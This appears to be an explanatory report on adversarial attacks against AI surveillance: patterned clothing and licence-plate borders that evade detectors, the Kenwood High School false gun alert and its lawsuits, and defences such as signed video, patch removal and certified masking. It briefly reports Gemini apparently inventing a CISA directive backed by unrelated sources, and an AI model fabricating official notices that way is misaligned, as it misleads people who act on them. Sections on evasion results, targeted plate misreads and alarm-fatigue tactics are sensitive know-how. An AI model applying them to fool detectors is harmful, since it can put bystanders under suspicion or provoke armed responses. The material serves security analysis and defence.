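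Carscoops (2026) later reported weaker results. With the pattern only on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops also points out that a person could easily tell this car apart from others.

The test doesn't show how much the pattern itself contributed. A car without visible windows looks less like a car, so plain vinyl over the whole vehicle might have had some of the same effect. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with plain vinyl or say how many passes the camera missed.

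### Why results get worse outdoors

Dela Cruz and colleagues had warned about this kind of gap before either demonstration. They argue in their review that success with one camera at one distance can't support strong claims about real use, citing REAP, a benchmark for adversarial patches, and newer studies that vary the camera or the distance. One of those studies is the six-camera test of the 2019 patch, in which results depended heavily on the camera.

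Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, measured how much less effective their attack was in a car park than on a computer. They designed a printed border that surrounds a number plate without covering it, and tested it on fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose parameters they had. They photographed the car from up to 50 feet (15 metres) away and up to 20 feet to either side, and used a drone to take more pictures from above.

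| Test | Change in the rate of correct readings |
|---|---|
| Border added to the photos digitally | down 72.5% |
| Printed border, full sunlight | down 60.0% |
| Printed border, all photos | down 49.2% |
| Printed border, night with camera flash | up 35% |

At night, the flash made the reflective plate shine while the border stayed dark. The researchers think the border then helped the software find the plate, because they had designed it to make the detector draw a larger box. They did not test infrared cameras, so the border's effect on plate readers that use infrared light is unknown.

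Halving the number of correct readings may not hide a journey. Suppose a camera normally reads 90% of plates correctly and the border reduces that to about 46%. If the readings are independent, a car that passes five such cameras still has a 95% chance that at least one of them reads its plate correctly.

Distance weakens a pattern because fewer pixels record it. The table below assumes a camera with a 90-degree view that records pictures 1,920 pixels wide, and a detector that, like many, shrinks them to 640 pixels wide before processing.

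| Distance from camera | Pixels across a 50 cm shirt front | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 240 | 80 |
| 5 m | 96 | 32 |
| 15 m | 32 | 11 |
| 50 m | 10 | 3 |

Many tests of adversarial clothing took place within five metres. At 15 metres, a detailed pattern covers only about 11 pixels, so just its largest shapes remain. At 50 metres, a whole adult is about 11 pixels tall after the image is shrunk, so the detector might miss the person whatever they are wearing. A camera with a narrower view keeps more detail.

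Another problem is that fabric folds and stretches as the wearer walks, so the camera records a different pattern from the one the software optimised.

A software update can suddenly make an attack ineffective. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that adversarial clothing is "mostly security theater" because updates can defeat it and most of it has had no serious testing. Wearers get no warning when a shirt stops working, since the cameras look the same after an update. noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their models on them. That may slow the companies down, but it also makes the patterns harder for outsiders to check.

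### Would a real attacker bother?

Security researchers disagree about how much adversarial examples matter in practice. Sceptics argue that attackers pick the easiest method that works, which is rarely an adversarial example. The fraudsters who got into the Chinese tax system used a video made from a photograph, and children have passed age checks with pictures of game characters. Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems* mentions a US unemployment fraud worth $2.5 million, in which someone reportedly got fake driving licences past the face checks of the identity company ID.me, but it doesn't mention an adversarial example either.

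Opponents of street cameras use even simpler methods. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a Flock camera a few times a week and blocks its view with a sign taped to a snow rake. Others destroy the cameras. Gizmodo reports that reflective sprays and plate covers, which are almost always illegal, are still the most common suggestions in privacy forums.

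These methods work without any knowledge of the model, and a software update can't let a camera see through a sign. People can also see at once whether the methods have worked. Disguises may not need optimising either. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested designers' disguises on real people instead of altering image files. They concluded that digital perturbations work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

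The other side argues that computed patterns used to be rare because they were hard to make, and that AI has made this much easier. Kalidasu and Ganapathy used commercial AI models, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to write all of their code. Both of the study's main technical ideas also came from the models. One was to account for the plate's angle when searching for a pattern. Without that step, the license plate reader read more than twice as many plates correctly. The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing, and needed only 240 training photos of one car.

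Computing power is also easier to get. Swearingen estimated that the search would take seven years on a home computer, but a machine from a local startup programme cut this to three months. Weckert, an artist, could use free research software. The Blaze reports that another researcher, Max Harari, is developing a patterned frame for number plates. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) lists AI-generated patterns and physical barriers among the methods people are now trying.

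The 2026 results on commercial vision-language models show that black-box attacks are also improving. An attacker may not even need a black-box attack if the camera runs its model on the device, because anyone who obtains the camera may be able to extract the model and study it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy assumed that kind of access. They did not test their border on commercial readers, to avoid helping criminals, so their study is better evidence of what it takes to design an attack than of how well the attack works on the road.

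The sceptics have better evidence about what attackers have done so far, but their argument depends on prices, which are changing quickly. A computed pattern makes most sense where the simple method is illegal or easy to notice, so a burglar at a warehouse at night would probably still choose a mask and a hood. Police can stop a driver for covering a plate, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas because it leaves the plate fully visible. It would be an obvious choice for a driver who wanted to avoid both the camera and a fine, though no court has ruled on it.

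Confirmed cases would help settle the dispute, but they are hard to collect because successful evasion rarely leaves a record. Even if police found a burglar's jacket with an adversarial pattern, they might take it for an ordinary one. Known fraud cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy methods, which are easier to notice.

### An official warning that nobody could trace

In spring 2026, a claim circulated that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had issued Emergency Directive 26-34, ordering audits of AI video surveillance because of a new attack called "pixel blindness". Tech Jacks Solutions' *Unverified Claim* (2026) reports that the directive did not appear on the public list where CISA posts such orders when it issues them. The firm also found no attack of that name in the research literature.

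The firm had found the claim through Google's AI model Gemini, and the five sources attached to it were general marketing material about surveillance products. It concluded that an AI model had probably made up the directive. Its check covered the list as of early March, but it would be odd for a binding order on this subject to leave no other public record. An operator who receives such a warning can check CISA's website for the directive before paying for an audit.

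### Who benefits from clothes that fool cameras?

People are buying these clothes, whether or not they work. By 4 September 2026, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to noRecognition's crowdfunding campaign, which had a goal of $5,000. Weckert sells the Berlin shirt, and Gizmodo names two other brands, Urban Privacy and Cap_able.

Buyers worry that software can now turn street camera recordings into a searchable history of who went where. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that US police had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people by description, such as "person on skateboard". Some searches included a person's race or signs of their political views. Jalopnik reports that officers have used the system to stalk their wives. It also cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cameras' stolen-car alerts were false.

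Swearingen wants to stop software from automatically adding a name and a time to recordings, but doesn't object to the recordings, which can help to solve a crime. A guard could still watch the footage, but finding one person in thousands of hours of it would take much more work. This distinction is reasonable, and it means that a garment can be useful even if it often fails. Someone who passes 100 cameras a day and avoids detection by half of them leaves a much less complete record. The same shirt is much less useful for hiding a single visit to a clinic or a meeting, because one detection is enough to reveal it.

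A bright pattern may backfire, because an officer who can search by description could type in "green and pink shirt", and any camera that detected the wearer would help to find them. Swearingen is trying to make patterns that look ordinary, such as a scarf nobody would notice. Weckert, by contrast, treats the shirt's visibility as part of its purpose. The artist's website describes it as a sign that not everyone agrees to machines monitoring them, and "not a tool for evading the police", so it works as a protest even if every camera detects the wearer.

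The security objection is that a pattern that hides a protester will also hide a burglar. Swearingen answers that criminals "can already wear masks". A mask works in an empty car park, but it attracts attention in a shop or an office lobby, where an ordinary-looking scarf would not. Swearingen's answer therefore gets weaker as noRecognition makes its patterns look more normal. For now, the patterns are too conspicuous and unreliable to add much to what a burglar can already do.

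Patterns for number plates can also harm other people, because a misread plate could match another driver's. When Kalidasu and Ganapathy added their border digitally, the plate reader misread 47% of the plates it detected. They designed a second border to produce a specific false number, two characters different from the real one, and the printed version succeeded in 14% of the photos. Such a border gives the driver some privacy, but the police could stop the owner of the other plate instead.

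## What happens when a false alert reaches people, and who answers for it?

A false alert can send armed police to the wrong person even after someone has recognised the mistake. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Police arrived 17 minutes after reviewers had cancelled the alert, and handcuffed four teenagers. No attacker was involved. The students are suing the software company, the county, the school board and individual officials, and no court has yet decided who was at fault.

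### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search video from their existing security cameras for visible guns. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff review an alert before it goes to the school district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel it, and are supposed to notify the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

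Taki Allen, 16, was eating crisps while he waited outside the school with three friends after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
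| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the students' complaint, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer commented, "It's the Omnilert."

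Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal had relayed a cancelled alert. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the message only after police said officers had already cleared the grounds.

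The principal examined the evidence carefully, but it was out of date. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the principal then sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot doesn't update when someone cancels the alert. The report that reached the officers on patrol described a person with a weapon and left out the most important fact, that the alert had been cancelled.

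Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Each could have passed it on by mistake. If every recipient of a cancelled alert independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26%

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts. The office also found that the district loses control of notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking*.

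Accounts of what caused the alert differ slightly. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near hip level and held something that stuck out slightly past the fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. Both can be true, since a shiny bag held at that angle would look more like a gun than the same bag lying on a table.

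Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers a moving object, not a person's race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete because a model that isn't given a person's race can still make more errors with dark skin, for example if a dark object stands out less against it. Comparing false alert rates for different groups of students would be a better test. Davis also raised the possibility of human bias, asking whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

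The district says it trained principals in person before turning the system on, but it provided no attendance records, so the inspector general couldn't confirm this. It retrained all administrators in November 2025. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that police responded to another Omnilert alert at Parkville High School a few weeks after the Kenwood incident. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon. Better handling of cancellations helps only when a reviewer has cancelled the alert.

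### Were 99% of the alerts wrong?

The students' complaint alleges, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County were false. Matthews reports narrower findings from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

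An alert can be right, or at least reasonable, even when the police aren't needed. Some of the forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector would also be correct to report a school police officer's holstered gun, though nobody would need to call for help. The 1% figure measures how often staff needed the police, so it can't be used to work out the error rate, which is how often there was no gun.

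Even so, most of the forwarded alerts were probably false, because guns in schools are so rare that even software with a very low error rate produces many more false alerts than true ones. This is the base-rate problem, which also arose in Pollanen's imaginary city.

This illustration assumes a district the size of Baltimore County's, with the 9,500 cameras given in the inspector general's report (the district itself says "over 7,000"). It also assumes that the cameras run all year and that the software wrongly flags something once in every 10,000 camera-hours.

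9,500 cameras × 8,760 hours = 83.2 million camera-hours a year

83.2 million × 0.0001 = about 8,300 false flags a year

8,300 × 0.04 = about 330 forwarded to the district

The last line uses the inspector general's finding that monitoring staff filtered out 96% of flags. If one student brings a visible gun to school that year, and the system reports it, the share of forwarded alerts that are true is

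1 / (1 + 330) = about 0.3%

The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

| False flags per camera-hour | False alerts forwarded in a year | Share true, with one real gun | Share true, with ten real guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 330 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 33 | 3% | 23% |

If there was one real gun, 97% of the alerts would still be wrong with a detector ten times as good as the one in the main example. The top row may be closest to what happened in Baltimore County. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and 2,000 in two years would be 1,000 a year. But the false-flag rate is unknown, because some of those alerts were reasonable and the cameras film empty corridors for most of the year.

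The same arithmetic explains why a high score from the model should not have been very convincing. The complaint says that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. Suppose that figure is accurate on a test collection in which half the pictures contain guns. A score of 90% then means that such an image is nine times as likely to come from a gun as from something else. If only one in 10,000 objects that the camera records is a gun, the odds after seeing the image are

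1/10,000 × 9 = 9/10,000

or about one chance in 1,100. The score is still useful for choosing which images a person should check, but it isn't the chance that a student is armed.

In the main example, the district's central office would get almost one false alert a day, while each of its 165 schools would get about two a year. Central staff get plenty of practice at recognising mistakes, and may get tired of them, but a principal gets almost no practice. At Kenwood, the central reviewers cancelled the alert in two minutes, and the principal passed it on.

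### Errors at other schools

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania turned off an AI weapons detector after it repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026), published in November. The product, Wi-AI, uses sensors near the entrances instead of cameras. The sensors measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns it associates with a concealed weapon.

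The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said that it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that the school was a test site, not an operational deployment. The case is therefore weak evidence about products that schools rely on every day. Even 95% accuracy could have left staff with many false alerts. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed students, and 1,000 of them came in each morning, staff would have to deal with 50 false alerts before the first lesson.

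The opposite error may have occurred at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then killed himself. A student injured in the attack alleges that the school's Omnilert system was working but did not detect the handgun before the first shots. Matthews notes that the allegations have not been established in court.

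A camera system can only detect a gun that is visible to a camera, so a gun in a waistband or a bag would cause no alert, however good the model. It matters a great deal to the lawsuit whether Antioch was a failure of the model, the camera's position or the school's understanding of the product.

These detectors do sometimes find guns. Carder (2026) writes in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that an AI system in one school district identified six real firearms. Julian Jones, the Baltimore County councilman who asked for a review after Kenwood, said the schools and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent "bad outcomes". Finding six guns could easily justify several hundred false alerts if a trained reviewer could dismiss each one in a minute, but much less easily if even a few ended with police pointing guns at children.

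### What could an attacker do with the same weaknesses?

None of these cases involved an attacker, so we can only infer what someone could do deliberately. Making a model report an object that isn't there has worked with road signs but has not been demonstrated for guns on security cameras. An attacker might not need that technique, however. At Kenwood, a bag of crisps in the wrong position was enough to cause an alert, and a realistic toy gun would presumably do so more reliably.

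An attacker might trigger a false alert to provoke an armed response. People already do this by phone in a crime called swatting, where a caller reports a false emergency so that armed officers rush to someone's home or school. A phone call is simpler than fooling a detector and can come from another country. But the police may find an alert from a school's own camera more believable than an anonymous caller, because it comes with a picture and a location.

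An attacker could not count on a false alert leading to an armed response. The Kenwood alert did so only because the software made an error, Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert and the principal missed the cancellation. The attacker would also have to put something in front of a camera that is recording. The last step before the police response may be the weakest, because the officers acted on a report passed on outside the alert system. Someone who sent a school official a convincing fake screenshot might get the same response without fooling any model, though that would be closer to an ordinary hoax than to an adversarial attack.

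The other possible aim is to wear down the staff's attention before a real intrusion. Psychologists have studied this effect, called alarm fatigue, in which people respond less often or more slowly after many false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. When a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them, with no way to know whether they had picked the right ones.

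People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners check luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone reviewing gun alerts may see a real gun in fewer than one alert in a hundred.

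If school staff behaved like the volunteers, an attacker could cause a series of false alerts at one entrance and then use that entrance for a real intrusion. The false alerts would lower the share of true ones, and staff would respond less often. Staff might also assume the camera was faulty and raise its alert threshold or turn its alerts off. Hempfield's decision shows that a school will abandon a detector that is wrong too often, although ending a trial is much easier than removing a system that parents have come to expect.

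There are good reasons to doubt that this plan would work so well. The volunteers' mistakes had few consequences, whereas someone reviewing a gun alert knows that a mistake could get people killed. A jump from two false alerts a year to ten in a week at one entrance would also attract attention, and the recordings would show what had caused the alerts. The plan would be more likely to succeed at a busy site that already gets many false alerts, where a few more would not stand out.

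An attacker who wants to provoke an armed response needs somebody who trusts the alert too much, while an intruder needs somebody who trusts it too little. A large district can have both kinds of people, because its central staff see false alerts constantly and its principals hardly ever do. Telling everyone to take alerts more seriously, or less seriously, would therefore reduce one risk and increase the other.

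### Who is legally responsible?

The four Kenwood students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. They are suing Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They allege negligence, false imprisonment and violations of their constitutional rights, including unreasonable searches and seizures. They want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures and training.

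The inspector general's findings come from an official investigation, while the complaint gives one side's case, so some of the main points are better established than others.

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| Officials cancelled the alert within two minutes | The district and the students agree |
| The principal did not notice the cancellation in time | Finding of the inspector general |
| The way the alert appears on a phone could hide the cancellation | Finding of the inspector general |
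| The software showed no racial bias | Finding of the inspector general, disputed by Allen's family |
| The software gave a 90% probability of a gun | Allegation |
| More than 99% of the district's alerts were false | Allegation that goes further than the inspector general's figures |
| Omnilert was negligent | Allegation for the court to decide |

In the case against Omnilert, the students' lawyers must prove a direct link between the product and the harm, according to Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore quoted in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026). Omnilert has said its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. It could also argue that the reviewers made the right decision and that the harm came from a phone call 11 minutes later.

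Gilman responds that what school officials and police did afterwards doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's own negligence, and adds that Omnilert's accuracy claims don't seem to match real-world use. The inspector general's finding about phones may help the students more than any accuracy figure, because it connects the principal's mistake to the design of the notifications, and the alert system a company sells includes cancellations as well as detections.

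School and police officials have a different problem, which is that the district's procedures allowed an alert it had quickly cancelled to reach patrol officers as an active threat. A colleague at the school had reported a weapon to the officers, which is a better reason to act than a computer's score. But a representative of their own department had helped to cancel the alert, and three of the four students they handcuffed had only been near the one in the picture. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or a search, and that being near someone in an alert should not justify detention.

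In the Antioch lawsuit, filed in May 2026, the injured student is suing Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained its system over an alleged failure to detect a weapon, rather than a false alert. The student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit what the system can detect.

A company can't protect itself from both kinds of lawsuit by moving its alert threshold, because any change that reduces missed guns increases false alerts, and vice versa. Telling customers plainly about both kinds of error would help, because both cases depend partly on what the company led schools to expect.

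Regulators can act on misleading claims even if no one has been hurt. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, a US company that makes walk-through AI weapon scanners, of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The complaint cited a school where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. In the settlement, Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims about its products' performance, and some schools got the right to cancel their contracts.

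The FTC did not have to prove that a false claim had caused a particular injury. Proving that is the hardest part of the Kenwood students' case against Omnilert. But the FTC settlement mainly helped the schools that had bought the scanners, and a student handcuffed by police because of a false alert would still have to sue.

Local politicians have more direct control because they approve the budgets. In *The Baltimore Sun*, Parker and Pryce reported that leaders in Baltimore City and Baltimore County proposed reviews of their AI security systems after the Kenwood incident. The city's schools had agreed to pay Evolv $5.5 million, and the county's schools had a $2.6 million contract with Omnilert through 2027.

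None of these cases settles who would be responsible if someone had caused the alert on purpose. The attacker would be the obvious person to blame, but might be impossible to identify or unable to pay damages. US courts often hold a company or public body responsible for failing to guard against someone else's foreseeable wrongdoing. Each published demonstration of a fooled detector makes it harder for a seller to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

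## Which defences work, and how should a system be tested?

No single defence protects a surveillance system against every attack. Signing video stops attackers from altering footage on its way to the model, but it doesn't stop someone from wearing a shirt with a pattern that fools the model. Software that removes adversarial patches from images does well in benchmarks, yet researchers have made one set of clothes that defeated nine defences. Most published tests use single images, so an operator still has to measure how many false alerts and missed events the whole system produces.

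### Protecting the video link

A camera can sign its video so that the receiving software can detect any change. The camera computes a short fingerprint of each stretch of video and signs it with a secret key stored in a chip. The software recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint. Also signing the time stops an attacker from replaying old footage, and encryption stops outsiders from watching the video.

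*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) suggests that an attacker could sharply reduce a detector's accuracy by altering video sent over an unprotected link. The researchers computed one faint pattern from footage of vehicles 1,500 metres away and added it to videos filmed at other distances. YOLOv3's accuracy score typically fell by more than 95%. They needed the model's parameters to design the pattern, but an attacker using the finished pattern needs access only to the camera or its output stream. They didn't test a defence, but a signature check would reject frames altered after the camera signed them.

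A signature proves where the pixels came from, but the camera will also sign a picture of a scene staged to fool the software, such as a patterned shirt or a phone held in front of the lens. A signature also doesn't help if the attacker changes the pixels after the software has checked and decoded the video, as the main attack in *FrameShield* would require. In a remote identity check, the user owns the camera, so the operator also needs evidence that nobody has tampered with the phone or app.

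### Removing patches from the picture

Some defences look for a patch in each image and cover or smooth it before the detector runs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine of these defences on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch. The table gives results for three of the nine, scored by average precision for detecting people, where 1 is perfect.

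| Defence | Average score | Worst score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | – | – |
| NutNet | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 0.76 | 0.41 | about 30 seconds |
| SAC | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.04 seconds |

NutNet, which looks for regions that differ from ordinary images, had the best average. It takes 0.07 seconds per image, or about 14 images a second, so using it with a camera that records 25 frames a second would require a faster computer or skipping frames. PAD is far too slow for live video.

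The researchers also photographed 30 printed patches at up to nine metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on. PAD performed worse than many of the others because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them, which could hide a person even when nobody was attacking the system.

Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were harder to remove. NutNet raised detectors' scores by only 0.07 to 0.10 against such patches made by two methods. But these patches were weak attacks, since undefended detectors still scored above 0.7.

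### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the picture. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used earlier is

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation. The inner part is the attacker's optimisation problem from earlier, and in the outer part the developer adjusts the parameters θ to make the worst loss small. If the software attacks each training image in ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The model also often becomes less accurate on ordinary images, as FrameShield did.

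A model trained this way mainly resists the kind of attack used in its training. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a person detector that other researchers had trained against faint noise, with changes of up to four brightness steps per pixel. In digital tests, the detector scored 0.94 on people in randomly patterned clothes and 0.06 on people in clothes with a bold pattern designed to fool it.

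A detector can also do worse when the patches it was trained on differ from those it faces. In tests on stop signs, *AdROD* (2026) found that a detector trained on attacks against people did noticeably worse than one trained on attacks against stop signs. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly designed new patches against YOLOv10 and retrained the detector on them. Each round made the detector harder to fool, but the training only partly repaired the damage done by patches from later rounds.

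Lébé and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by limiting how sharply the model can react to any change:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

If the Lipschitz constant L is 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 can change the output g by at most 0.5, whatever attack produced it. Combining this limit with adversarial training raised average precision by up to 0.15 on attacks not used in training. But the limit applied only to the part of the detector that classifies objects, not the part that positions the bounding boxes. The method also prevents developers from starting with a pretrained model, as they do for many surveillance products.

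### What does a certificate guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof. For patches, this is usually a proof that no single patch up to a given size, placed anywhere in a particular picture, can change the model's answer for that picture. The proof holds for any pattern an attacker could print.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, does this by covering parts of the picture with blank masks. The software has enough masks that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the permitted size. Suppose the model classifies a clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch:

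- If the first mask covers the patch, only honest pixels remain. The model gives the right answer whichever second mask the software adds.
- If the first mask misses the patch, the model may give a wrong answer. But one of the second masks will cover the patch, and the model will then give the right answer, so the wrong answer can't be unanimous.

The software therefore looks for a first mask under which all the second masks agree, and returns that answer.

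*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Without an attack, its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. PatchCleanser's main drawback is the time it takes, because the number of masked copies grows with the square of the number of masks.

CertMask uses one round of masks and reports a higher figure, 75.5%, but its guarantee looks doubtful. In the main test, exactly six masks cover any possible patch. If the masked copies give different answers, the software returns an answer that appears exactly six times, or the most common one if there is no such answer. An attacker could let a seventh masked copy give the right answer while all the others give the same wrong one. No answer would then appear exactly six times, so the software would return the wrong answer because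 it is the most common. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure to rely on.

Both percentages come from clean test pictures, but the operators of a system in use don't know whether an incoming picture already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods cannot certify a picture once a patch has changed the model's answer. Its own method can, and achieved 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the picture.

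These results are for classifiers, which give one answer for a whole picture. A detector has to find each object, and a patch can cover most of a small one. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs a detector on many masked copies of an image and combines the bounding boxes, which works as long as the patch leaves enough of the object visible. A patterned shirt and trousers cover nearly everything but a person's head and hands, so a mask that removed the pattern would remove most of the person too.

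*DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier method, could certify about 60% of the dogs in one photo collection against a patch close to the animal, and dogs were among its best results. Both methods certify only against attacks that hide objects, so neither rules out an attacker creating a false detection.

In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, ObjectSeeker did worse than NutNet against one common patch attack on YOLOv3, scoring 0.69 to NutNet's 0.87. However, ObjectSeeker is a certified defence, and its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

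### Detecting that an attack is under way

A system can also warn that its input looks manipulated, without trying to correct it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. It measures how widely the model's internal features spread across each set, and how those features vary when it adds random noise to the images. It then mixes the two sets and splits them at random many times to see how large a difference arises by chance, and raises a warning if the real difference is larger than nearly all of those.

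On 65 short videos, USAD detected 81.5% of the attacks with no false positives. The videos showed people applying eye make-up or practising archery, not surveillance scenes, and the attack altered them digitally. Each test compared 40 frames with clean frames from the same category.

No false alarms in 65 tests is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.5%. At 25 frames a second, a camera produces 54,000 batches of 40 frames a day, so a 4.5% rate would mean about 2,400 false alarms a day. The researchers set the method's false-alarm limit at 5% in their main tests. An operator would need a far stricter limit, which would make the method miss more attacks.

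Ordinary changes in a scene could cause further false warnings. USAD's two measures wrongly flagged 8% and 10% of batches of clean images from a slightly different collection. Rain and darkness change a street camera's images more than that.

USAD also needs a fair number of altered images in each batch. In a test on batches of 50 still images, it detected 65% of attacks when five of the images were adversarial. When only one was, it raised a warning 5% of the time, no more often than for clean batches. An attacker who alters a few frames to cause one false alert might therefore escape notice.

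The strongest part of the study is its test against an attacker who designed the images to evade USAD. USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten images and almost all batches of 20, but every image in those batches was adversarial.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes software that provably rejects every adversarial image whose perturbation stays within a set size, rather than relying on a statistical test. It also rejects some clean images. A login page could respond to a rejection by asking the user for another photo, but a surveillance system watching for intruders can't capture the same moment again.

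### Comparing frames, cameras and sensors

An attack that works on one image may fail when the system compares several. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest looking for sudden breaks in a person's path and for disagreement between visible and thermal cameras. If the thermal camera shows a warm human shape where the ordinary camera shows nobody, the system can alert a guard. Their paper reviews other people's experiments and doesn't measure how well such a warning works.

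*AdROD* located patches in video using changes over time, and did so more precisely than a version that relied on the model's uncertainty. In those tests, the researchers added the patches digitally, to one object per frame.

The rule for combining cameras matters as much as the number of cameras. Suppose an attacker can hide from each of two cameras 75% of the time, independently, and each camera sends two false alerts a day. If either camera can raise an alert, the attacker goes undetected 56% of the time and guards get four false alerts a day. If both must agree, false alerts nearly disappear, but the attacker goes undetected 94% of the time. Where hidden intruders are a concern, either camera should be able to raise an alert, and guards should check when the cameras disagree.

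The calculation is too optimistic if both cameras run the same model, because one pattern could fool both. A second camera helps more if it films from another direction and uses a different kind of detector. The heat-activated shirt's visible pattern worked only at viewing angles within 35 degrees, so a camera to the side might still detect its wearer.

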